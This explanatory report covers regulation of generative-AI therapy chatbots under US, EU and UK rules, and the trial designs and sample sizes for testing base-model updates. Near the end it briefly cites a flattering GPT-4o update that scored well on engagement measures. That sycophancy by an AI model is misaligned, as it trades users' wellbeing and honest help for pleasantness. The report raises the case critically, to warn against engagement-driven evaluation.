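On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Moen's tracker omits this paper and states that nothing public followed the November meeting. The paper is explicitly not guidance and changes no policy. The FDA invites comments on 26 questions and had received more than 500 when RAPS's *GenAI* covered the responses. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

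In the paper, the FDA considers judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Manufacturers would run standard tests on the finished product rather than on the base model alone, then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, possibly including a clinical trial. They could repeat the same tests after a change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the options for later changes range from keeping an internal record to getting FDA authorization first, with change control plans as one possible route. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect model suppliers' changes, and whether suppliers might confidentially file model details for the agency to consult.

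The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favors this, arguing that a trial before launch tests one version in one population, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with FDA applications, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound, because a company monitoring 50,000 patients can detect harms that a trial of 106 users almost certainly could not.

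Monitoring is much worse at measuring benefit. When software reads a scan, a later biopsy may show whether it was right, but no record shows how a depressed patient would have felt without her chatbot. Average symptom scores would fall even if an update had halved the benefit. Monitoring could therefore replace some pre-launch safety evidence, but a therapy chatbot would still need a randomized trial to show that it works.

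Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will let later data fill gaps in the evidence. The agency has offered to do this for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to follow through. She also points out that current quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, whereas a generative device may drift without any design change.

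One generative therapy product has reached American patients without FDA authorization but with the agency's agreement. Under the TEMPO pilot, the FDA can choose not to enforce its usual requirements, including authorization before sale, for devices used in a Medicare payment program. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic entered the pilot with Unpacked, a product in which an AI voice agent delivers CBT by telephone under a clinician's oversight. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* confirms that Unpacked is on the market but not yet authorized. SonderMind, another participant, plans an app for depression and anxiety that patients would use alongside therapy or medication.

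In return, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, companies collect data on patients' outcomes, report problems periodically and are expected to apply for authorization later. The FDA suggests that they propose performance goals, but it doesn't list a control group among the information it may request. If the goal were, say, an average fall of 4 points on the PHQ-9, the waiting-list group in the Therabot trial would have met it. Limbic's earlier trial is of limited help here because it tested a text app against a workbook and found no clear advantage in symptoms.

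Most chatbots that people use for support fall outside all of these rules, because their sellers describe them as wellness products. Slingshot's Thomas Hull told the committee that Ash was a wellness product and that existing safeguards were enough. Slingshot can therefore replace Ash's base model without asking the FDA, as long as it doesn't claim that Ash treats a disorder.

### Changes under European and British rules

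The European Union and Great Britain also regulate a therapy chatbot as a medical device if its seller claims it treats an illness. In the EU, private organizations called notified bodies check all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. The table compares what happens when the seller wants to change an approved product.

| | When a change needs outside review | Can the seller get changes approved in advance? |
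|---|---|---|
| United States | When it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, through a predetermined change control plan |
| European Union | Makers tell the notified body about substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices; for the highest-risk devices, changes that could affect safety or performance need its approval | The AI Act provides for this, but its rules for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet |
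| Great Britain | Broadly similar, under rules based on older EU law; makers of most devices in the lowest risk class certify their own products | Regulators have agreed on principles, which do not exempt anyone from the law |

Under EU guidance for devices still sold under the older law, a changed algorithm or a new treatment feature is a significant change, and fixing an error that poses no safety risk is a minor one. A new base model would almost certainly count as significant. Rewriting the system prompt is harder to classify, because the algorithm stays the same but every reply may change.

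The EU's AI Act comes closer to the American approach. The seller of a high-risk system needs a new assessment if it makes a change that affects compliance with the law and that it did not plan for in the original assessment. Changes that it planned for and documented may not need one. The provision on planned changes was written mainly for systems that keep learning after sale, so lawyers may disagree about whether it covers replacing one finished model with another.

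In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, jointly published principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on evidence and transparent to users. American and British officials were still discussing better frameworks for generative AI at a 2026 conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. For now, a therapy chatbot may fall into the lowest risk class in Great Britain and a higher one in the EU. Its seller could then need to involve a notified body before changing the base model for patients in the EU, but could make the same change in Great Britain on its own authority.

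## Trials designed to continue as the model changes

A regulator can approve a change of base model in advance, but someone still has to test whether patients do as well on the new model. Statisticians have developed several trial designs that can add a new version without starting over. No published trial appears to have used such a design to compare a therapy chatbot's old and new base models. But researchers have tried most of the designs on simpler mental health programs, and a few health chatbots have changed during a study.

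### A new model arrives in month six

Suppose a company is testing its CBT chatbot, which runs on model A, against a workbook. Sixty-five people join each month, and the software randomly assigns half to each group. Everyone fills in the PHQ-9 after eight weeks. In month six, when about 390 people have joined, the supplier releases model B and announces that it will retire model A in a year.

The company could switch the whole chatbot group to B and continue the trial. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes something close to this. It treats the trial as a test of the whole system, including its users, its interface and the way developers update it, and lists a switch to a new language model among the changes to expect. The company would learn whether people did better with a product that kept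 changing than with a workbook. A hospital buying a subscription might want to know this if it expects the next updates to be about as good as the last ones. But the trial would not show whether B is better or worse than A.

Rosenthal and colleagues also caution that the risks of continual learning may outweigh its benefits for high-risk uses and for fully autonomous systems. A therapy chatbot that someone uses alone at night comes close to that description.

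The other designs all randomize people, or conversations, between versions.

| Design | Whom the software randomizes once B arrives | Comparison | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous evaluation | New users, among all versions in service | Symptoms under each version | Which version to withdraw |
| Platform trial | New participants, to A, B or the workbook | Each version with workbook users who joined over the same period | Whether B works at all, and perhaps whether it beats A |
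| Response-adaptive trial | New participants, with odds that favor the version doing better | Versions, after correcting for the changing odds | Which version is probably best |
| Micro-randomized trial | Every user, again at each conversation | The hours after a conversation with A and with B | B's short-term effect, but not its effect over eight weeks |
| Factorial trial | New participants, to combinations of model and another feature | A with B, and the feature's presence with its absence | The effect of each, and whether one depends on the other |
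| Randomized staged rollout | Existing customers, to switch now or later | People who have switched with people still waiting | Whether switching helps or harms current users |

### Continuous evaluation

In *Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies* (2013), Mohr and colleagues proposed that a health service or app store offer several programs, or several versions of one, and routinely collect their users' outcomes. It would withdraw versions with poorer outcomes and add new ones at any time, so testing before launch and monitoring afterwards would become a single process.

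In the invented trial, the company would offer version B alongside version A. It would have to decide beforehand which outcome to judge them by, how much worse a version must perform before it is withdrawn, and how to assign users to versions. The last decision matters most because users who chose B might differ from those who chose A. The company should therefore assign versions at random, which makes continuous evaluation a randomized trial with no fixed end.

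Ethics committees may object to approving a treatment that will change. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science*, which promotes the same method, asks committees not to make researchers "lock down" an intervention when participants consent. That is reasonable if the change is only a reworded exercise. But a new base model can change every reply, so participants should at least agree beforehand that the model may be replaced, even if they aren't told which one they are using.

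### Platform trials and the leapfrog design

A platform trial adds and removes treatments under one master protocol, usually with a shared control group. It is also adaptive if its results trigger these changes under rules written beforehand. *Platform trials*, a review for anesthesia and surgery researchers, says the distinction between platform and adaptive trials is often blurred.

From month six, the company would assign new participants equally to A, B and the workbook. Two separate trials would need four groups, but a shared control reduces that to three. Sharing a control does not by itself show which version is better. *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* describes a trial that would test each drug against a common placebo but not against the other drugs. A company that copied this design could learn that A and B both beat the workbook,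 but not whether B had lost a third of A's benefit.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends platform trials for software that predicts risks such as sepsis. In these trials, each new model version enters as a new group and old versions leave. Fosset and colleagues consider their framework necessary but insufficient for language models.

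The closest example in mental health is a "leapfrog" trial of an online training program for people with depression, reported in *Demonstration of a ‘leapfrog’ randomized controlled trial* (Blackwell, Schönbrodt and colleagues, 2023). The trial recruited 188 German speakers between April and December 2021. The program asked people to imagine themselves in short audio scenes that began ambiguously and ended well. The main outcome was anhedonia, the loss of interest and pleasure. At first, the control group only filled in weekly questionnaires.

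Each time someone finished, the researchers recalculated a Bayes factor for each version, which is how many times more likely the results would be if the version were better than the control than if it were not. They began checking once 12 people in a group had finished. They dropped a version if its Bayes factor fell to a third. If it reached 3, the version became the new control for the others. Each group was limited to 40 people.

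| Version | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long sessions, mostly of 40 scenes | Dropped after 13 people had finished |
| 2 | The same schedule, with a fuller rationale and advice on recalling the scenes in daily life | Became the control after 21 people had finished |
| 3 | Shorter, more frequent sessions | Dropped after 15 people had finished |
| 4 | Fewer and shorter sessions at first, designed mid-trial because many people were dropping out | Reached the limit of 40 without beating version 2 |

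Version 2 reduced anhedonia more than questionnaires alone, with an effect size of 0.55. Blackwell and colleagues estimate that four separate trials would have needed 288 people. The trial shows that a small team can add, drop and promote versions while a trial is running, as a chatbot company would have to do.

It is much weaker evidence about the versions themselves. The researchers chose lenient rules to demonstrate every feature of the design with few people. In their simulations, a version no better than the control had a 9% chance of winning, and one with a true advantage of 0.2 had only about a 25% chance. Versions 1 and 2 had identical schedules, so luck may partly explain why one failed and the other won.

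Stricter rules require a much larger trial. *Using the 'Leapfrog' Design as a Simple Form of Adaptive Platform Trial* (Blackwell, 2024) simulates a trial with 150 to 450 people per group, which would detect an effect of 0.2 about 80% of the time and wrongly promote a version less than 5% of the time. A conventional trial would need 394 people per group for the same power. The leapfrog design saves the most participants when a version has no benefit, because it would drop about half of such versions at 150 people per group.

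The standard leapfrog rule has a drawback for model updates because it promotes only versions that are better. If B were exactly as good as A, the trial would probably drop B, even though the company is about to lose A. The company needs a rule that accepts B if it is not much worse than A. Blackwell and colleagues write that the design could be adapted for this, but their trial did not test it.

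### Letting early results steer later participants

In a response-adaptive trial, the odds of getting each version change as results come in. If version B's first users improve more than version A's, the software might give B to two-thirds of the next participants. Fewer people get the worse version, and the trial gathers more data on the promising one.

*Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress* (Newby, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 1,282 distressed Australian students. For two weeks, each student used a phone program on mindfulness, physical activity or sleep habits, or was in a control group that only answered twice-daily mood surveys. The researchers ran 12 small trials one after another. After each one, an algorithm updated its estimates of what worked for students with mild, moderate and severe distress, and set the odds of being assigned to each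 program in the next trial.

By the end, 453 students had received mindfulness, 431 sleep advice, 305 physical activity and only 93 the surveys. Among severely distressed students, physical activity (effect size 0.62) and mindfulness (0.53) did better than the surveys. Among mildly distressed students, physical activity (0.58) and sleep advice (0.47) did better.

The researchers found no significant differences among moderately distressed students, although the three programs beat the surveys by 0.39 to 0.47 in that group. Only 27 of these students had the surveys, so the algorithm had probably left too few controls to confirm effects of that size. Splitting students unevenly makes a comparison less precise than splitting the same number evenly. Among severely distressed students, comparing the 180 who had mindfulness with the 29 who had surveys is only about as precise as comparing two groups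 of 50.

Newby and colleagues calculate that a conventional trial would have needed 1,752 students to detect the smallest significant effect they found. This figure makes the adaptive trial look more efficient than it was, because a conventional trial with that many students would have had a good chance of detecting the effect in every comparison, while the adaptive trial did not.

Adaptive odds are most useful when a company has many candidate versions and wants to find a good one quickly. If the company wants to check that version B is no worse than version A, it should keep the groups equal in size. With four-fifths of participants on one version, it would need about 56% more people to get the same precision as equal groups would give.

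An algorithm can also adapt the treatment itself by choosing what to send each person. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) randomized 1,121 adults to text messages chosen by a learning algorithm, messages chosen at random, or messages that only asked about mood. Over 60 days, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24% across the groups. The groups did not differ significantly, so the trial did not show that learning from users improved the treatment.

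### Randomizing conversations and components

In a micro-randomized trial, the company would randomize conversations instead of people. Each time a user opened the chatbot, the software would randomly pick model A or B, then ask about their mood that evening or whether they had done the activity they planned. Every user would try both models many times, so differences between people would largely cancel out.

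This lets the trial use fewer participants. Suppose people rate their mood from 0 to 10, and one person's ratings vary from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 2. About 150 people with 28 conversations each would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between the models, if no conversation affected the mood rating after the next one. But everyone would have used both A and B by week eight, so researchers could not tell from the final PHQ-9 scores which model was better. Statisticians are working on ways to estimate longer-term effects from such trials, as in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025), but these methods can't replace data from people who used only B for eight weeks, which such a trial doesn't collect.

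Mental health researchers have mostly used the design to learn when short messages help. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to study therapy-based texts and mood. *Low-burden preventative digital mental health interventions for first-year college students* reports a pilot with new students.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) applied micro-randomization to language models. Over five weeks, 25 trainee therapists practiced talking to simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose whether they got feedback from a language model, and whether they reflected on the session as a whole or on particular things they had said.

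This was also a factorial trial, which randomizes two or more features at once. Compared with general reflection and no feedback, detailed reflection alone lowered students' ratings of how much they had learned by 0.55 points on a 7-point scale, and feedback alone raised them by 0.05. Students who had both detailed reflection and feedback rated their learning 1.29 points higher (95% range 0.29 to 2.29), although the separate effects add up to a fall of half a point. If the researchers had tested the features separately, they might have discarded both.

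The same could happen with a new base model. Instructions written for A may be too cautious or too wordy for B, so B might do badly with the old system prompt and well with a new one. In month six, the company could assign participants to A or B, each with the old or the new prompt. Every participant would provide data on both the model and the prompt, so the trial would need few more people than a trial of just one. Checking whether the best prompt depends on the model would take a larger trial, because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

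In Louie and colleagues' trial, higher ratings also didn't always go with better skill. After the combination that students rated highest, they used strong questions less in their next session. The researchers suggest that students were exploring other techniques. The result could also be due to chance, since this was one of four skills and the result only just reached significance. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed this possible problem.

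### Randomized staged rollouts

Software companies often release an update to a few users first. If a company picks those users at random and keeps the rest on the old version for long enough, the release doubles as a trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts for language-model features that influence what users do, with monitoring and stopping rules written beforehand.

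The company might give B to a random 5% of its customers and watch for missed crises and complaints. If nothing alarming happened, it would expand B to a random half and compare PHQ-9 scores eight weeks later. It would switch everyone to B only after that comparison. Where clinics supply the chatbot, the company could instead switch whole clinics in random order until all had B. This is called a stepped-wedge trial, and Fosset and colleagues suggest it for re-testing corrected models.

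A rollout reaches far more people than a trial that recruits through advertisements. If 21,000 customers took part and one in five filled in the PHQ-9, the company would have about 2,100 scores for each model. But if people who dislike B stop answering, B will look better than it is. The company should therefore compare response rates as well as scores, and keep contacting people who have stopped using the app.

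A rollout among existing customers also doesn't measure how well B works for new patients. Many existing customers have already learned the exercises with A, and those whom A didn't help have mostly left. B might do no harm to the people who remain but still be a poor first treatment for someone who is currently depressed. The company would need to randomize new customers as well and analyze their results separately.

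### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group depends on the standard deviation of the scores and the smallest difference that matters:

people per group = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring success at 2.5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of success if the true effect is as assumed. With a standard deviation of 5 points on the PHQ-9, the formula is about 525 divided by the square of the difference. For a non-inferiority trial, the margin replaces the difference, assuming the two versions are equally good. The last column uses the invented trial's recruitment of 65 people a month and leaves out dropouts and the eight weeks of treatment.

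| What the company wants to show | Difference or margin | People per group | Months of recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B beats a control by about as much as Therabot beat a waiting list | 3.5 points | 43 | 1.3 |
| B is no more than 1 point worse than A | 1 point | 526 | 16 |
| B is no more than half a point worse than A | 0.5 points | 2,102 | 65 |

Retesting a chatbot after every update would take as few people as the first row shows only if the benefit were large. In the November 2026 meta-analysis, generative chatbots reduced depression by the equivalent of about 1 point. Showing that B has a benefit that small would take 526 people per group, even against a control.

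The invented company could not recruit enough people for the second row. A will be withdrawn a year after B arrives, and the last participants need eight weeks to finish, so the company has about ten months for recruitment, enough to enroll 650 people. If it closed the workbook group and split all 650 between A and B, it could test a margin of about 1.3 points. If it kept the workbook group, the margin would have to be nearly 1.6. With that margin, a chatbot that had beaten the workbook by 2 points could lose most of its advantage and still pass.

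The number of people needed depends on how B really compares with A. If B is half a point better, 234 people per group are enough to show that it is no more than a point worse. If B is half a point worse, the same test needs 2,102 per group. The company can recruit fewer people if it adjusts for participants' starting scores. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment cuts the 526 per group to about 394. But if a quarter of participants dropped out, the company would again need to recruit 526 per group for 394 to finish.

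### Four ways to get the wrong answer

**Comparing people who joined at different times.** By the time B arrives, about 195 people have already been assigned to A. They joined earlier than B's users and may differ from them, so the company should compare A with B using only people who could have been assigned to either version, as Blackwell and colleagues did. It can then use A's early users only to compare A with the workbook.

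A statistical correction may not make the early data usable. Newby and colleagues weighted each student by one divided by her chance of getting the program she got, which corrects for assignment odds that change over time. This works if every program was available throughout the trial. Nobody could have been assigned B before month six, so no weight can show how the early participants would have done with it.

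**Effects that carry over.** A user who learned from A on Monday to question her thoughts may feel better because of it on Tuesday, after talking to B. B may also receive A's conversation as part of its input and copy its style. Both effects make the models look more alike than they are. The surest way to prevent this is to keep each participant on one version for the whole course. Blackwell and colleagues let people finish the version they had started even after dropping it from the trial. In a micro-randomized trial, the company could switch models weekly instead of at every conversation and ignore data from the first few days after each switch, though this would leave less data to analyze.

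If the company tests for a difference between versions at the usual 5% level ten times as the data accumulate, and stops as soon as it finds one, it has about a 19% chance of announcing a difference when the versions are identical. Alpha-spending keeps the overall chance to 5% by dividing it among the planned looks. Newby and colleagues planned three looks and reserved most of the 5% for the last. If the looks are equally spaced, the standard version of their rule requires a *p*-value below about 0.0002 at the first, 0.012 at the second and 0.046 at the third. A company that uses Bayes factors has to simulate its decision rule beforehand to find out how often it would promote a useless version.

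The problem also grows with each update. Suppose the company tests ten successive models against A, and every one is really one point worse. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing a test with a 1-point margin, so the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated long series of updates to software that makes medical predictions. Under simple rules that compared each update with the original or with the latest approved version, accuracy often declined gradually. When they set an error allowance for the whole series and also tested updates against earlier approved versions, they prevented most of the decline and still approved most of the real improvements.

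Feng and colleagues studied software that regulators judge by its accuracy, and assumed that the patient population stayed the same. A therapy company would get far less information from each patient, so a stricter error allowance would raise the sample sizes it needs above those in the table.

By the time B's first user has an eight-week PHQ-9 score, about 120 more people have joined the invented trial. An algorithm that adjusts the odds of assignment every day needs a faster measure, such as messages sent or thumbs-up ratings. It would then shift people toward whichever model is more pleasant or harder to stop using. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did well on measures of this kind.

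The company can adjust the odds only when symptom scores come in, as Newby and colleagues did with their two-week programs, or keep the odds fixed. Poor results on quick measures are still good reasons to stop a version. If B misses crises or users abandon it in the first week, the company need not wait for PHQ-9 scores. But engagement alone, however high, should not be enough to promote a version.

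### Health chatbots that changed during a study

MARVIN, a family of Canadian health chatbots, has a registered protocol that its developers call an adaptive platform trial. *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* (Ma, Achiche and colleagues, 2024) describes versions for people with HIV, pharmacists, breast cancer patients and families of children with infections. Each version goes through design workshops, a usability test with 30 people and a larger test with up to 150. The researchers can add new versions and drop ones that fail.

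The original MARVIN gave scripted replies. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement*, from December 2025, reports that the team is rebuilding it to include large language models, a bigger change than the one in the invented trial. But the protocol has no control groups and doesn't randomize people between the old and new systems. The researchers can find out whether people consider the new MARVIN usable, but if ratings rise, they won't be able to tell how much of the rise came from the language models and how much from having different users. *Coconstructing CHAMP, an Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Pediatric Infectious Symptoms Management*, a May 2026 protocol for the children's version, follows the same master protocol.

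A chatbot can change every week during a trial. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, a September 2026 protocol from outside mental health, describes a chatbot for people recovering from a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The chatbot runs on Doubao Pro-32k, a commercial model from ByteDance. Researchers read every conversation log daily, two experts check a fifth of the replies each week, and the team uses the errors they find to update the system weekly. This careful supervision should benefit patients, but it also means that the trial will test many successive versions of the system, with too few people on each to compare them.

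Neither protocol concerns therapy, and neither includes a randomized comparison of successive models. Once a therapy company is running a trial, it could add such a comparison with modest extra effort, because the hard parts, such as recruiting people and collecting their scores, are already in place.

### Which updates justify a trial

A company can't run a thousand-person trial every time it changes a sentence in a system prompt, so it needs cheaper ways to screen updates. The cheapest is to send the same test messages to the current model (A) and the updated one (B). Suppose 60% of A's replies to unhelpful thoughts ask for evidence. About 2,000 replies from each model would be enough to show that B's rate is at most 5 percentage points lower, and software can collect them in hours.

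In a shadow deployment, which the 2026 framework for regulated software also recommends, B drafts replies to real patients, but the patients never see them. Clinicians can then compare B's drafts with A's replies. This covers problems that nobody thought to include in the test messages, but it tests only one reply at a time. The patient always responds to A's reply, so when B's draft differs, clinicians can't see how the conversation would have continued with B.

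*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a way to reuse results from old trials of medical risk models. When an old and a new model make the same prediction about an earlier participant, her result can count for both. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this cut the number of new participants by 46.6%. The method won't work for a chatbot's new base model, because two language models almost never write the same conversation. It might work for a new crisis filter, because if the old and new filters would both have let through everything a participant wrote, she would have had the same conversation under either.

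| Update | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Stricter crisis filter | Simulated crises and old messages, replayed with consent |
| New reminder time or reworded exercise | Factorial or micro-randomized trial, judged by whether people do the exercise |
| New sentence in the system prompt | Test messages, followed by a trial only if the replies change substantially |
| New base model, a few hundred users | Test messages and shadow deployment, then a small rollout with clinicians watching; a 1-point loss would go unnoticed |
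| New base model, many thousands of users | The same screening, then a randomized rollout with a 1-point margin |
| First generative version of a scripted chatbot | Platform trial with both versions and a control group |

A 1-point margin is practical only for large sellers, and a half-point margin only for the very largest. Smaller companies that rely on the same supplier could pool their users, since their models will all be replaced at about the same time. Each company would randomize its own customers between the old and new models, and a joint analysis would estimate the average change. That average could hide the fact that the new model made one product much worse, but each small company would have some evidence from patients instead of none.

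Even a large seller will have to leave some models out of its randomized trials. If its supplier releases a new model every few months, the seller could screen them all and enter only the most promising in a randomized comparison once a year. That comparison should also include the seller's current version and the version from its original trial.
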